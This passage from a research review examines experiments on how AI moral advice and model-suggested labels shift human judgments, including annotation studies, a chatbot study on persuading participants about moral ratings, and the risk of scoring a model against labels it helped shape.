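Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, used dilemmas closer to ordinary life than trolley problems, which few annotation projects consist of. In one, someone has agreed to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds that it would fetch $300 online. In the first of three studies, 189 people in the UK judged six such cases on a 100-point slider from the selfish option to the generous one. Before each judgment, they read four sentences that GPT-4o had written in favour of one option, attributed to either ChatGPT or a philosopher.

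Participants who read selfish advice and those who read generous advice ended up about 13 points apart, and the named source made no significant difference. But when Landes and colleagues analyzed each dilemma separately, they found that advice credited to ChatGPT had a significant effect in only three of the six. With fewer than 200 participants split between two sources, the study could easily have missed small effects in the others. Still, advice that shifts the majority judgment on the footbridge dilemma may have little effect on judgments of more mundane cases.

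In their second study, Landes and colleagues had 490 participants judge one of two dilemmas before and after receiving advice from a chatbot. They chose these dilemmas partly because advice had already changed people's judgments of them, so the results apply more to dilemmas where advice is known to have an effect than to typical ones. The change in participants' ratings differed by roughly 24 points between the two kinds of advice on the dilemma. Before the test, the chatbot had given some participants sensible advice on other problems and given others nonsense, such as recommending daily interpretive dance to a struggling project team. Participants who received the nonsense noticed it and trusted the chatbot less, yet its advice on the test dilemma moved them about as much as it moved the others.

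In the third study, with 663 participants, the chatbot always recommended the selfish option and gave good reasons, no reasons or absurd ones. Good reasons worked no better than none, which matches the follow-up by Krügel and colleagues. Across the groups given good reasons or none, the average answer fell from 25.3 to 16.9 on a scale from −50 (selfish) to 50 (generous). Absurd reasons, such as the claim that laptops can become sentient and feel underappreciated, moved answers about seven points away from the recommendation.

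The average participant thus still favoured the generous option after advice against it. Many of these shifts would show up in a dataset of numerical ratings but would not change the label in one that recorded only which option people preferred. Landes and colleagues also report that participants largely denied that the advice had affected their answers, and many of them may have been right, given how small the shifts were.

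Two larger projects had similar findings on whether the source of advice matters. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) covers 6,896 people in 12 countries. They generally trusted human moral advisors more than AI ones but still tended to adjust their judgments towards the AI's advice. In a dissertation of four studies, Wolff found no meaningful difference between the influence of AI and human advisors.

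### A chatbot with instructions to change ratings

Participants in most of these experiments read a fixed text. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people at the University of Hong Kong instead talked to a chatbot whose hidden instructions were to change their minds. They rated the immorality of eight events, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, on a scale from 1 to 9. After rating an event, they talked with the chatbot for five minutes, speaking aloud while it answered in text, and then rated the event again.

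For four of the events, the chatbot discussed the event itself, with instructions to lower the participant's rating if it had been above 5 and raise it if it had been below 5. For the other four, participants chatted about a neutral topic, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs. Two weeks later, 47 of the 53 participants rated all eight events again.

The chatbot pushed 26 of the 47 participants in the analysis towards stricter judgments on some events. Their average rating of those events rose from 3.19 to 4.44, and was 4.67 two weeks later. On events where the chatbot argued for leniency, the average among all 47 fell from 7.48 to 6.98, and then to 6.81. Average ratings did not change after the neutral chats.

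The chatbot always pushed participants towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to move that way anyway when people repeat them (regression to the mean). Teng and colleagues checked for this by comparing the persuaded ratings with neutral-chat ratings that had started on the same side of the midpoint. Within the session, only the persuaded ratings moved, so the immediate effect looks real. But some of it may come from spending five minutes thinking about the event, which participants in the neutral chats didn't do.

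The evidence for a lasting effect is weaker. By the follow-up, high ratings had also fallen for events that the chatbot had never discussed, so some of the apparent persistence could be ordinary drift. The follow-up ratings didn't differ significantly from those given straight after the conversation, although Teng and colleagues describe the effect as growing over the two weeks.

Participants also rated how much punishment the wrongdoer deserved, and those ratings changed much less consistently. A small overall shift right after the conversation had disappeared two weeks later. Teng and colleagues suggest this is because the instructions targeted immorality and not punishment. If so, a person's rating on one moral question can change while a closely related judgment stays mostly the same.

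They also conclude that participants were unaware of the attempt to influence them, because participants found the persuasive and neutral chatbots equally likeable and convincing. But someone can like a chatbot and still notice that it is arguing for one side. Krügel and colleagues provide much better evidence of unawareness, because they compared people's beliefs about their own judgments with what similar people said after the opposite advice.

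### Counterarguments to a person's own verdict

People who have already committed to an answer might be harder to persuade. To measure how often they change their answers, Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, asked 56 younger adults (aged 19 to 28) and 74 older adults (65 to 83) in Japan to rate both trolley dilemmas on a six-point scale from "definitely inappropriate" to "definitely appropriate". An experimenter then reminded each participant of their answer and played a video of ChatGPT writing arguments against it. Participants read the arguments aloud and rated the dilemma again.

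About a third changed sides, 32% on the switch dilemma and 37% on the footbridge. Older adults did so more often (39% and 41%) than younger adults (23% and 32%), but this difference was not quite significant (p = 0.08). Older adults' ratings did move significantly further on the switch dilemma. Age is also hard to separate from familiarity, because 84% of the younger group had used a language model before, compared with only 12% of the older group.

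People who found a dilemma difficult were more likely to reverse their judgment, but general trust in AI didn't predict reversal in either dilemma. In the footbridge dilemma, older adults who reversed scored lower on most of the cognitive tests.

These reversals can't all be attributed to the model, because no group rated the dilemmas twice without a counterargument. The scale had no neutral point, so a participant could change sides by moving a single step, from "somewhat inappropriate" to "somewhat appropriate", and some people would do that if an experimenter just asked again. Reading an opposing case aloud in front of the experimenter may also have felt like a correction. Tamura and colleagues seem to have anticipated this, since they told participants afterwards that the AI hadn't found their judgment wrong. The study also included no counterarguments from humans, so it can't show whether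 ChatGPT's were unusually persuasive.

Even so, the footbridge figure makes it harder to explain Ikeda's null result by Japanese culture. A more plausible explanation is that the encounter was less intense for Ikeda's participants, who read a short piece of advice online, than for Tamura and colleagues' participants, who read aloud a case against their own answer. In Wolff's fourth study, people also decided before receiving advice, and opposing advice made their decisions much less stable, particularly in everyday cases. Answering first therefore doesn't guarantee that people will stick to their own view.

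### Biased recommendations in hiring

Trolley experiments randomize which option the advice favors, but a real model may consistently favor the same one. A University of Washington team led by Kyra Wilson studied this problem in 2025 using a choice with moral stakes but no single right answer. The team asked 528 people in the US to act as recruiters for 16 jobs, from housekeeper to nurse practitioner, and to pick three of five candidates to interview for each job. Two candidates were white men and two were Asian, Black or Hispanic men, all four equally qualified. The fifth was unqualified and was included to disguise the purpose of the study.

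Participants made their first selection without recommendations. In later rounds, a simulated AI gave neutral, moderately biased or severely biased recommendations. The researchers based the moderate level on the biases of real models. Participants picked white and non-white candidates at equal rates when they had no recommendations or neutral ones. When the recommendations were moderately biased, participants favoured whichever group the AI favoured. They followed severely biased recommendations about 90% of the time.

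That 90%, like an acceptance rate, includes choices people would have made anyway, so the evidence of influence comes from comparing it with the unaided round. Having people first take an implicit association test, a sorting task meant to reveal unconscious associations, reduced the bias by 13%.

The hiring task shows how people can pass on a bias without making an obvious mistake. The qualified candidates were equally good, so a recruiter could defend any single choice between them, and the bias is visible only across many choices. Similarly, reviewers could reasonably approve each of a model's lenient verdicts on borderline lies and still produce a dataset that leans towards leniency.

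### From one dilemma to hundreds of items

The footbridge figures are a poor guide to how far suggestions move an average moral label. Philosophers designed the trolley problem to set two strong intuitions against each other, while a typical annotation project contains hundreds of ordinary items, including some on which nearly everyone agrees. Landes and colleagues' inconsistent results suggest that the effect varies a great deal between items. A small average effect can still matter if the model's suggestions are biased in the same direction on most items.

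An annotator who sees 500 labels from the same model may learn where it goes wrong and check those cases closely, or may find the first 50 labels sensible and stop reading the rest carefully. An experiment with one dilemma, or even eight, can't show which happens, and a participant who sees only one piece of advice has little basis for judging the advisor.

The form of the suggestion differs too. Teng and colleagues' chatbot and Tamura and colleagues' counterarguments opposed whatever each person had said. In pre-annotation, everyone sees the same label, including people who already agree with it and so can't move closer to it. Annotators also get no arguments in reply to their judgments, and a reviewer with written guidelines and instructions to find errors may be more critical than someone receiving friendly advice.

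On the other hand, participants in these experiments had to give their own verdict after reading the advice, and disagreeing took no more effort than agreeing. When a label is pre-filled, agreement can be the default. If objecting takes more work, as it did for Islam and Goldwasser's reviewers, people have a reason to keep the model's answer even when it hasn't persuaded them.

This difference also reverses the effect of inattention. Participants in a trolley experiment who ignore the advice still have to answer the question, so they add an independent judgment to the results. But an annotator can ignore the item and leave the model's label in place, in which case the dataset records the model's answer as a human one.

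## Experiments on suggested labels in annotation

Other researchers have studied suggestions in annotation itself by giving people ordinary labelling tasks, often dozens of items long, with or without a model's suggestions. In many of these tasks, careful people can disagree about the right label, as they can with moral items, though the tasks don't ask for moral verdicts.

### Labels with and without GPT-4's suggestions

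*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) used conversations from 2022 in which small groups of New Yorkers talked about getting through the pandemic and deciding whether to get vaccinated. Community workers had written a codebook of 20 labels, with definitions and examples, to sort what people said. One label is for mistrust of the vaccine, and another is for the influence of family and friends on health decisions. An annotator reads a quote and ticks every label that applies, or none.

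In each condition, five crowd workers labelled each of 200 quotes. A control group saw only the quote, while three other groups also saw the labels that GPT-4 had chosen for it. One group saw them in a line of text that began "Suggested tags", another saw the same line with a note that the tags came from AI, and the last saw the suggested options highlighted in the answer form. Each worker took part in only one condition. The total was 410 workers, counting some replications, although the published abstract gives 350.

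Schroeder and colleagues then calculated the share of GPT-4's labels that the annotators had also applied. They counted a label as applied if at least three of the five annotators had chosen it, and repeated the calculation with stricter thresholds. The ranges in the last column cover the three ways of displaying the suggestions.

| Annotators who chose the label | Share of GPT-4's labels, no suggestions shown | Share of GPT-4's labels, suggestions shown |
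|---|---|---|
| At least three of five | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least four of five | 24% | 56–65% |
| All five | 8% | 28–38% |

In the control group, which didn't see GPT-4's suggestions, a majority of annotators chose only 40% of the same labels for the same quotes. Without that comparison, the 81–87% would have looked like a strong endorsement of GPT-4's labels.

How the suggestions were displayed made less difference than the suggestions themselves. Majorities of annotators adopted more than 80% of the suggested labels whether or not the screen mentioned AI, which fits the finding from the moral advice experiments that naming the source matters little. Highlighting produced the most unanimity, with all five annotators choosing 38% of the suggested labels.

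A majority vote can exaggerate how far individuals moved, because a label that goes from two votes to three counts as a complete change. As a rough estimate from the table, the average annotator applied between 30% and 54% of GPT-4's labels without suggestions, depending on how many votes the labels without a majority got. With suggestions, the average annotator applied between 65% and 78%. The suggestions therefore raised the share by 11 to 48 percentage points, and the true increase is probably closer to the middle of that range.

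The result also held when Schroeder and colleagues used suggestions from Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, instead of GPT-4. Majorities of annotators adopted 65% of Llama's suggestions.

### Four quotes or nineteen

One of the 20 labels, "Basing decisions on data", is for speakers who considered data, research or evidence when deciding about the vaccine. Without suggestions, a majority of annotators applied it to four of the 200 quotes, making it the rarest of the three personal motivations in the codebook. When GPT-4's suggestions appeared as text, a majority applied it to 19, and it tied for second with wanting to get back to normal. A health department would get a different picture of the community from each set of labels, even though people decided on every label in both.

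The F1 scores for this label suggest that most of the extra 15 came from GPT-4's suggestions. F1 equals twice the number of matching labels divided by the total number of labels in the two sets. GPT-4's labels scored 0.36 against the unaided annotators and 0.81 against those who saw its suggestions. Both scores would fit if GPT-4 suggested the label for 18 quotes, including all four that the unaided majorities chose (2 × 4/22 = 0.36), and the assisted majorities accepted 15 of the 18 and added four others (2 × 15/37 = 0.81). An appendix table gives GPT-4's count as 12, but 12 suggestions couldn't score above 0.77 against the assisted majorities' 19 labels.

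On this reading, at least 11 quotes carry the label because GPT-4 proposed it. Those labels may still be correct. With 20 options to consider, annotators may have overlooked this one when GPT-4 didn't suggest it. Or GPT-4 may count any mention of reading about the vaccine as considering evidence. That definition is broader than people would apply on their own, but they will accept it when they see it.

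### Scoring a model against labels it helped to make

Schroeder and colleagues also used the reviewed labels to evaluate the model that had suggested them. They took the annotators' majority vote as the reference and calculated GPT-4's F1 score for each of the 20 labels. The average was 0.47 when the annotators had worked unaided and 0.79 when they had seen GPT-4's suggestions as text. GPT-4's answers were the same in both calculations, so the whole increase came from the change in the reference labels. Llama's average also rose, from 0.44 to 0.79, when its suggestions had influenced the reference labels.

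The increase varied widely between labels. For community organisations that provide health education and support, GPT-4's score rose from 0.20 to 0.76. For discussion of life after the pandemic, it stayed at 0.81. Annotators already largely agreed with GPT-4 about which quotes discussed the future, so its suggestions had much less disagreement to remove.

The score of 0.47 may understate how well GPT-4 labels, so the other 0.32 may not all be inflation. In an earlier trial, Schroeder and colleagues had found low to medium agreement among unaided annotators, depending on the label. A majority vote of five such annotators is a noisy reference, and noise lowers even a very good model's score. GPT-4 and Llama also agreed with each other (average F1 of 0.62) more than either agreed with the unaided annotators. The two models may have detected things that people missed, or they may both apply the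 codebook in a way that people don't.

If people did miss things, some of the rise to 0.79 reflects better reference labels. But the score would also have risen if the annotators had accepted bad suggestions. A more informative check would be to score each model against the labels that annotators produced with the other model's help. If Llama also scored much higher against the GPT-4-assisted labels, that would suggest that the labels had moved towards something the two models share, which could be the truth or a common bias.

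Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that researchers wouldn't normally evaluate a model on labels it had influenced. But this can easily happen by accident once a dataset is shared, because people who later test a model on it may not know which model suggested the labels. It can also happen openly, as in X-Value, where two of the models that rechecked the human labels were later among those tested.

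### Time and confidence

Schroeder and colleagues predicted that suggestions would make annotators faster. Annotators in the control group spent an average of 54 seconds on each quote, while the groups that saw GPT-4's suggestions averaged between 66 and 79. The assisted groups also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were for each quote, which may explain why they were slower. But a single rating takes only a few seconds, so the suggestions are unlikely to have saved much time.

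Other studies have found that suggestions save time, and the difference may depend on how much work it takes to enter an answer. When annotators only tick a box, they spend nearly all their time reading the quote and deciding, and a conscientious annotator still has to do both when given a suggestion. Suggestions save more time when people would otherwise have to type an answer or mark out a passage. This would explain why Islam and Goldwasser's reviewers, who would otherwise have had to highlight the people in a tweet and assign each a role, reported that suggestions at least halved their time. For moral data, suggestions may therefore save little time on a simple verdict and much more on a written rationale.

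Annotators who saw suggestions also reported, on five-point scales, that they understood the task better, were more confident in their answers, and felt better able to explain the community's concerns. These effects were small to medium. But assistance did not significantly change how often annotators failed the test questions that Schroeder and colleagues had mixed in with the quotes. The failure rate across all conditions was 11.6%.

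These questions could detect only basic misunderstandings, because the researchers had picked ones that nearly everyone answered the same way in the earlier trial. The assisted annotators may have understood the harder cases better or worse than unassisted annotators did. Either way, their confidence is poor evidence that the labels reflect their own judgment, because confidence was higher in the groups whose labels had moved towards GPT-4's.

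### The same annotators in two rounds

With only five people per quote, some of the difference between Schroeder and colleagues' groups could come from who happened to be in them. Francis, Leuzinger and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT, why can't anyone afford a house?*, avoided this problem by having the same people label with and without a model's suggestions. The annotators labelled English social media comments about the housing market, recording how concerned each writer was, which factors the writer thought affected affordability, and what the writer thought made the situation better or worse. They worked alone in the first round, and in the second they corrected labels that a language model had filled in.

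The annotators agreed much more in the second round. The distribution of their labels also changed significantly, as did the combinations in which labels appeared. Francis and colleagues conclude that pre-annotation erodes human subjectivity.

The order of the rounds makes this conclusion less certain. By the second round, the annotators had already labelled a whole dataset, so they may have settled into a routine, understood the guidelines better, or grown tired. Any of these could change their labels, and the first two could also raise agreement. FULCRA's two rounds have the same problem.

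Francis and colleagues have a useful control in the model's own labels, which did not show similar shifts. This makes it less likely that the second round just contained different kinds of comments, but it can't rule out practice, which affects the people and not the model. To separate the effects of practice and the suggestions, half the annotators could have started with the model's labels, or everyone could have done a third round without them.

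*Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025) describes a small test with the opposite order. Two annotators first checked a model's yes-or-no labels for the sentiments and emotions in 40 short texts. They agreed with each other and with the model between 70% and 80% of the time. When they later worked without the model's labels, agreement fell only slightly, and the work took about 50% longer.

The apparent contradiction with the housing study may partly reflect the order of the rounds, since practice would raise agreement in whichever round comes second. That would add to the apparent effect of the suggestions in the housing study and hide some of it here. The two annotators had also just seen how the model used each label, and may have kept using the labels that way after the suggestions were removed. With so few people and texts, the test is weak evidence on its own, but an unaided round may not be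 fully independent if it follows an assisted one.

Suggestions can also influence expert analysts. Schroeder and colleagues cite an experiment by Choi and colleagues (2024) in which analysts identified the topics in a set of texts. Their lists of topics differed depending on whether they had seen a language model's list. This task is more open than choosing from a codebook, and the suggestion influenced which categories the analysts created. The closest equivalent in moral data is ValuePrism, where GPT-4 named the values at stake before any person did.

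### Good suggestions in a German opinion study

Suggestions can also improve labels, and the clearest example is an experiment from before ChatGPT. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media*, Beck, Lee and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 21 social science students to three groups of seven. (The first author is not the Beck of *Bias in the Loop*.) The students labelled German tweets as supporting government measures against the pandemic, rejecting them, commenting on them without taking a side, or unrelated to them.

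One group worked without suggestions. Another saw suggestions from a small language model that the researchers had trained on 200 tweets labelled by experts. The third started with the same model, but in the second half of the study, the model retrained on each student's own answers as they worked.

To compare the groups, Beck, Lee and colleagues had every student label 60 of the tweets the experts had labelled. Students without suggestions matched the experts 71% of the time, and their Fleiss' kappa was 0.48. Students who saw the fixed model's suggestions matched the experts 91% of the time, with a kappa of 0.78, and those who saw the retrained model's suggestions matched them 83% of the time, with a kappa of 0.65. The experts' kappa was 0.54 when they labelled all 200 tweets independently, so the students who saw the fixed model's suggestions agreed with each other more than the experts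 had.

The suggestions on these 60 tweets were unusually accurate, however. They matched the experts' labels 97% of the time for the fixed model and 94% for the retrained one, because the tweets came from the 200 that the researchers had used to develop the model. On expert-labelled tweets held back from training, the model's accuracy was 68%. A student who accepted every suggestion on the 60 tweets would have matched the experts almost every time. The test therefore shows that students benefit from correct suggestions, but it can't show how often they accept wrong ones.

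Beck, Lee and colleagues also looked for signs that students were accepting suggestions uncritically. The acceptance rate was close to 70% in both halves of the study, so the students didn't become less critical over time. They also corrected many of the model's mistakes. In the group with the fixed model, they changed 99 suggestions from "comment" to "unrelated". One of these was for a tweet about the protective suit Naomi Campbell wore on a trip. The tweet mentioned protective measures, but not the government's.

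Even so, the group's final labels leaned toward the model's most common mistake. Students without suggestions labelled 40.1% of the new tweets as unrelated and 34.6% as comments, while the group with the fixed model labelled 32.7% as unrelated and 41.5% as comments. The researchers had sampled the tweets at random, so the groups should have received similar mixtures. With only seven students per group, personal habits could explain some of the gap, but the gap is what one would expect if the students caught many of the wrong suggestions and missed others.

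A more favourable explanation is that the students may have learned to recognise indirect references to government measures from the suggestions, which came from a model trained on the experts' labels. The experts had labelled only 26.5% of their own random sample as unrelated and 44.5% as comments, so the assisted students' distribution was closer to the experts' than the unaided students' was. Beck, Lee and colleagues could treat the experts' labels as the standard, but a dataset of contested moral verdicts usually has no group whose labels can serve that purpose.

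They also left out one student from the group with the retrained model, who averaged less than a second per tweet and accepted nearly every suggestion. Removing this student was reasonable, since all the others took at least seven seconds. But it removed the clearest case of a person passing off a model's labels as human ones. A dataset builder who doesn't record response times might never notice such a person.

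### Studies that found little distortion

Beck, Lee and colleagues cite several earlier experiments in which experts received suggestions and showed no measurable bias. The tasks included marking parts of speech and finding particular terms in medical documents. Two newer studies also give some reason to think the large shift in the New York conversations isn't typical.

In *An Evaluation of Hybrid Annotation Workflows on High-Ambiguity Spatiotemporal Video Footage*, Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and colleagues (2025) had 18 university volunteers divide videos into segments and label each segment normal or abnormal. The videos came from collections that include surveillance footage, and it's often unclear where an event starts or whether it counts as abnormal. Each volunteer labelled five videos with suggested segments and five without. Half the volunteers started with the suggestions, which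 controls for practice much better than a fixed order does.

With suggestions, the average time per video fell 23%, from 190 seconds to 146, and 72% of the volunteers were faster. Agreement among the volunteers also rose slightly, from 0.62 to 0.67 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. To check for anchoring, Gutiérrez and colleagues compared each person's segments with a consensus of everyone who had labelled the video. The scores were almost identical, at 0.64 with suggestions and 0.63 without, and the researchers concluded that the suggestions had not distorted people's judgment.

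The consensus is a weak test of this, because three of the six volunteers whose labels formed it had seen the suggestions. If all three moved towards the model, the consensus would tend to move with them, and they would still appear well aligned with it. Comparing the assisted volunteers with a consensus of the three unassisted ones would have been more informative. The score also measures only whether two people divided a video in the same way, so it wouldn't change if one of them swapped the labels "normal" and "abnormal" on every segment.

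*Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?*, a later version presented in 2026, claims only that there was no large overall shift away from the consensus. That is a fair summary, since the small rise in agreement suggests that any convergence was modest. The procedure may have helped limit convergence. Volunteers had to watch each video in full before labelling it, and had to copy a suggested segment into their own workspace to use it, so doing nothing didn't count as agreement.

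The other study concerns the Global Terrorism Database, for which trained annotators extract facts about attacks from news reports. In *Large Language Models Are Effective Human Annotation Assistants*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) had them record nine details about each of 212 sets of reports, including the country, target, weapon and number of people killed. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, supplied the suggestions.

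Annotators worked 25% faster with the model's suggestions and adopted about 60% of them. They were selective, adopting 92% of the suggested countries but only 40% of the suggested locations. For one attack in Myanmar, the model suggested the wider area, while the experts preferred the village.

Gu and colleagues also report that annotators and the model agreed about 55% of the time when the annotators could not see its answers. The 60% adoption rate is only slightly higher, so annotators might have written most of the adopted suggestions anyway. The two percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the researchers calculated the 55% by matching the wording of the answers. The appendix also describes the 55% differently, as the agreement between annotators who had suggestions and annotators who did not. On that reading too, the suggestions seem to have had little effect, because the figure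 did not differ significantly from the agreement between separate groups of human annotators.

Agreement among the annotators rose when they had suggestions, so they probably converged somewhat. But the convergence looks much weaker than in the New York conversations, where the share of GPT-4's labels that a majority of annotators applied more than doubled.

### Ambiguity, expertise and the form of the question

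The two tasks differ most obviously in how easily annotators can check a suggestion. A news report usually makes clear which country an attack took place in, so annotators who doubt a suggestion can check it, as they can with the carbon dioxide figures in *Bias in the Loop*. Whether a speaker in a conversation was "basing decisions on data" depends on how broadly one reads the label, so the quote can't settle it. Gu and colleagues' data don't show whether suggestions had more influence on the vaguer details, such as location. A low adoption rate could mean that annotators resisted the suggestions or that the suggestions were poor.

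Ambiguity also varies between items within a task, and models can help identify the ambiguous ones. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that subject experts agreed with each other 93% of the time on texts that several models labelled the same way, but only 60% of the time on texts that divided the models. The study did not test suggested labels, but a suggestion has little room to change an answer that experts already agree on. An average over a whole dataset can therefore hide a large effect on its most contested items.

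Crowd workers, on the other hand, agreed relatively little on both kinds of text. If a suggestion gives them a common answer, it could raise their agreement even on texts that experts find clear. Schroeder and colleagues, who used crowd workers, caution that specialists or people with ties to the community might be harder to influence. The terrorism annotators had weeks of training and detailed conventions, such as recording an assassination by bomb as an assassination, where the model tended to call it a bombing. Expertise probably helps most when it includes rules like this one, which give annotators a clear reason to reject a suggestion. The analysts in Choi and colleagues' experiment were also specialists, but an open search for topics has few such rules.

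The form of the question may matter as much as the subject. Schroeder and colleagues' annotators could tick any number of 20 labels, so they could leave one out without having considered it. A suggestion then works partly as a reminder. It can't do so when someone has to choose between "wrong" and "acceptable", because both answers are already in view. Some of the shift in the New York conversations may therefore not appear in simple moral verdicts. It is more likely to appear when annotators choose from many labels, such as FULCRA's 58 possible values for each answer, or from lists of moral principles that might explain a verdict.

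The studies also differ in what they measured. Schroeder and colleagues compared assisted labels with those of people who had seen no suggestions, and found a large shift. Gutiérrez and colleagues compared labels with a consensus that the suggestions could have influenced, and Beck, Lee and colleagues used a test in which the suggestions were nearly always right, so neither study was well suited to detecting a shift. Gu and colleagues' results are the best evidence that suggestions can save time without changing many labels, but their task was the least like moral judgment.

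### No randomised comparison on moral verdicts

None of these experiments randomly assigned annotators to judge moral items with or without a suggested label. The moral advice experiments assigned advice at random, but each used only a few dilemmas. The annotation experiments used far more items, but their labels described the content of texts. The size of the effect on a typical moral dataset is therefore unknown, though most of the evidence suggests that annotators' labels would move towards the model's.

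There are two reasons to expect a smaller effect in moral annotation than in the New York conversations. The models in that experiment are now old, and if annotators would agree with a newer model more often anyway, its suggestions would change fewer answers. People also already have views on many moral questions, whereas few crowd workers have a view on how to apply a health department's codebook.

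Other considerations suggest that anchoring could be stronger for moral labels. A reviewer can't look up the answer to a contested moral question. Reviewers may also trust a newer model more, which would make its suggestions harder to reject on the items where human judgments differ from the model's. On a numerical scale of wrongness, a reviewer can move several points towards a suggestion without feeling that they have changed their mind.

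Islam and Goldwasser could have made a first estimate of the uptake of suggested labels by randomly assigning some of their reviewers to choose the tweets' moral foundations without them.

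## Why reviewers accept what they are shown

The experiments so far show that suggestions can change people's answers, but show less about why. The reason affects how far the results apply to moral labels. If reviewers keep a label because objecting takes extra clicks, the problem is mostly the form's design. But a better form won't change much if reviewers treat the model's label as evidence about what is right.

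### Coders who checked other coders

Statistical agencies faced this problem decades before language models. In a census, coders turn written answers about people's jobs and households into numbered categories. For the 1965 Swedish census, a second group of coders checked this work with the first group's codes in front of them. Lyberg (1986), in *Quality Control of Coding Operations at Statistics Sweden*, compared the results with codes chosen independently by three skilled coders. On an easy question, a person's relationship to the head of the household, checking cut the errors in one sample from 19 to 9 (53%). On industry, which has a three-digit code, it cut them from 80 to 53 (only 34%).

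These figures may slightly overstate how much the checkers missed. Lyberg treated the majority code as the true one, but the skilled coders disagreed with each other on 14% of the industry cases, so some of the "errors" that checkers left alone were defensible. The easy question also had so few errors that the difference between 53% and 34% could be due to chance. But Lyberg and colleagues found much the same in 2012, when coders who checked visible codes missed at least half of the errors.

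In *Errors in Housing Unit Listing and Their Effects on Survey Estimates*, Eckman (2010) planted errors in lists of homes to measure how much the lists influenced the workers who checked them. Before a household survey, workers often take an existing list of homes into the field, add any that are missing and delete any that don't exist. Eckman removed 556 homes from the lists for 49 areas in the United States and inserted 421 false ones. Other workers listed the same areas from scratch.

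The workers without a list recorded 82% of the removed homes and 87% of the others. The workers with a list recorded 65% and 96%. The list therefore helped people record the homes on it but made them more likely to miss the removed ones. After allowing for the removed homes being slightly harder to find, Eckman estimates that taking a home off the list lowered its chance of being recorded by 26 percentage points. Workers with a list also kept a quarter of the false homes. They all had years of experience, and each missed at least one removed home.

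The crowd workers who almost never added a value to GPT-4's lists for ValuePrism may have overlooked missing values in the same way.

Lyberg and colleagues explain such failures with four psychological principles, which Beck and colleagues later applied to AI suggestions. People try to save mental effort. They use rules of thumb, such as a first impression, instead of weighing each case. Liking a source, or feeling similar to it, can override their reasoning. People also expect a system to follow some logic, so they assume even an odd entry is there for a reason. A reviewer who sees "authority/subversion" on a dry news item may suppose the model detected something they missed.

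Reviewers sometimes accept what they are shown because of work rules or incentives to finish quickly. Eckman reprints a blog post by someone who checked addresses in New York for the 2010 US census. According to the post, workers who couldn't get into a building after two visits had to accept the existing entry, and the crew leaders and field supervisors who finished first were rewarded with extra work. One building had fewer than ten homes on the list, but a worker who checked it found more than 200 illegally divided rooms. Annotators who earn a fixed amount per item also have a reason to finish quickly, whatever they think of the model.

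### Six explanations

In the experiment that made anchoring famous, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1974) spun a rigged wheel of fortune that stopped at either 10 or 65. They asked people whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, and then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25 percent among people who saw 10 and 45 percent among those who saw 65. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from the number they are given and adjust away from it, but stop too soon.

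Psychologists often measure this pull by dividing the difference between the estimates by the difference between the anchors. Here that gives (45 − 25)/(65 − 10), or 0.36. A value of 0 would mean the anchors had no effect, and 1 would mean the estimates moved as far as the anchors did. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) puts the typical value for people at about 0.49.

A reviewer who gives some weight to a model's label may be reasoning well, because the label may contain useful information. Moving towards the number on a wheel of fortune is plainly a mistake, because that number has nothing to do with the question. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* raises the same issue about language models. When asked about invented quantities, a model gave answers close to the anchor, which was its only clue. The paper argues that to separate bias from sensible use of a clue, researchers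 would need questions that the answerer knows varying amounts about.

Adjusting from a starting value is only one way a suggested label could change an answer. The table lists six explanations and what each predicts.

| Explanation | How the suggestion changes the answer | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Adjustment from a starting value | People begin at the suggested value and don't move far enough from it | Even a value that people know to be random has an effect, mainly on numerical scales |
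| Saving effort | Accepting takes less thought or work than objecting | The effect grows with the work that an objection requires |
| Trust in the source | People defer to a source they like or consider competent | The effect depends on who made the suggestion and how good its earlier ones were |
| Taking advice as evidence | People treat the suggestion as a clue to the right answer | The effect is larger when people are unsure, and a random suggestion has none |
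| Persuasion by a rationale | The reasons change people's minds | Suggestions with good reasons work better than bare ones |
| Relief from a hard choice | The suggestion lets people stop deliberating | The effect is largest on painful or evenly balanced cases, and the reasons hardly matter |

Several of these explanations can apply at once, and some of their predictions overlap. Someone who trusts a model because it has usually been right is also treating its label as evidence. A large effect on difficult items would be consistent both with reviewers treating the label as evidence and with their relief at avoiding a hard decision.

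### The cost of objecting

The experiment by Beck and colleagues, published in the *Harvard Data Science Review* in April 2026, is the most direct test of effort. Each of 2,784 US crowd workers saw ten tables from company emissions reports. Above each table was a figure "according to the AI", and the participant decided whether it was correct. The researchers wrote these suggestions themselves to control the errors. The first three were either all correct or all incorrect. The other seven determined the participant's score, and four of them were incorrect.

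Some participants only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect, while others also had to type the right one. The extra work discouraged both valid and mistaken corrections, so those who had to type let more wrong figures through but rejected fewer correct ones. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, but the difference disappeared when Beck and colleagues adjusted for participants' characteristics. With four wrong figures and three right ones, a two-point gain in accuracy would require the rejection rate for correct figures to fall by about five points, and by more than that to offset the additional wrong figures accepted.

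Laziness may not fully explain this. A participant who had to supply a better figure needed to look at the table again, and might then have realised that the original was right, or found no better one. Someone reviewing a moral label can be in the same position, suspecting that "fairness" is the wrong foundation but with no better one in mind. If the form demands a replacement, the reviewer may keep the label, and the dataset will contain no sign of the doubt.

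The kind of error affected how often participants caught it much more than the typing did. They caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules about which emissions count. Checking most moral labels is more like catching this last group, since a reviewer can't judge whether a tweet expresses "authority" without understanding how the researchers define it.

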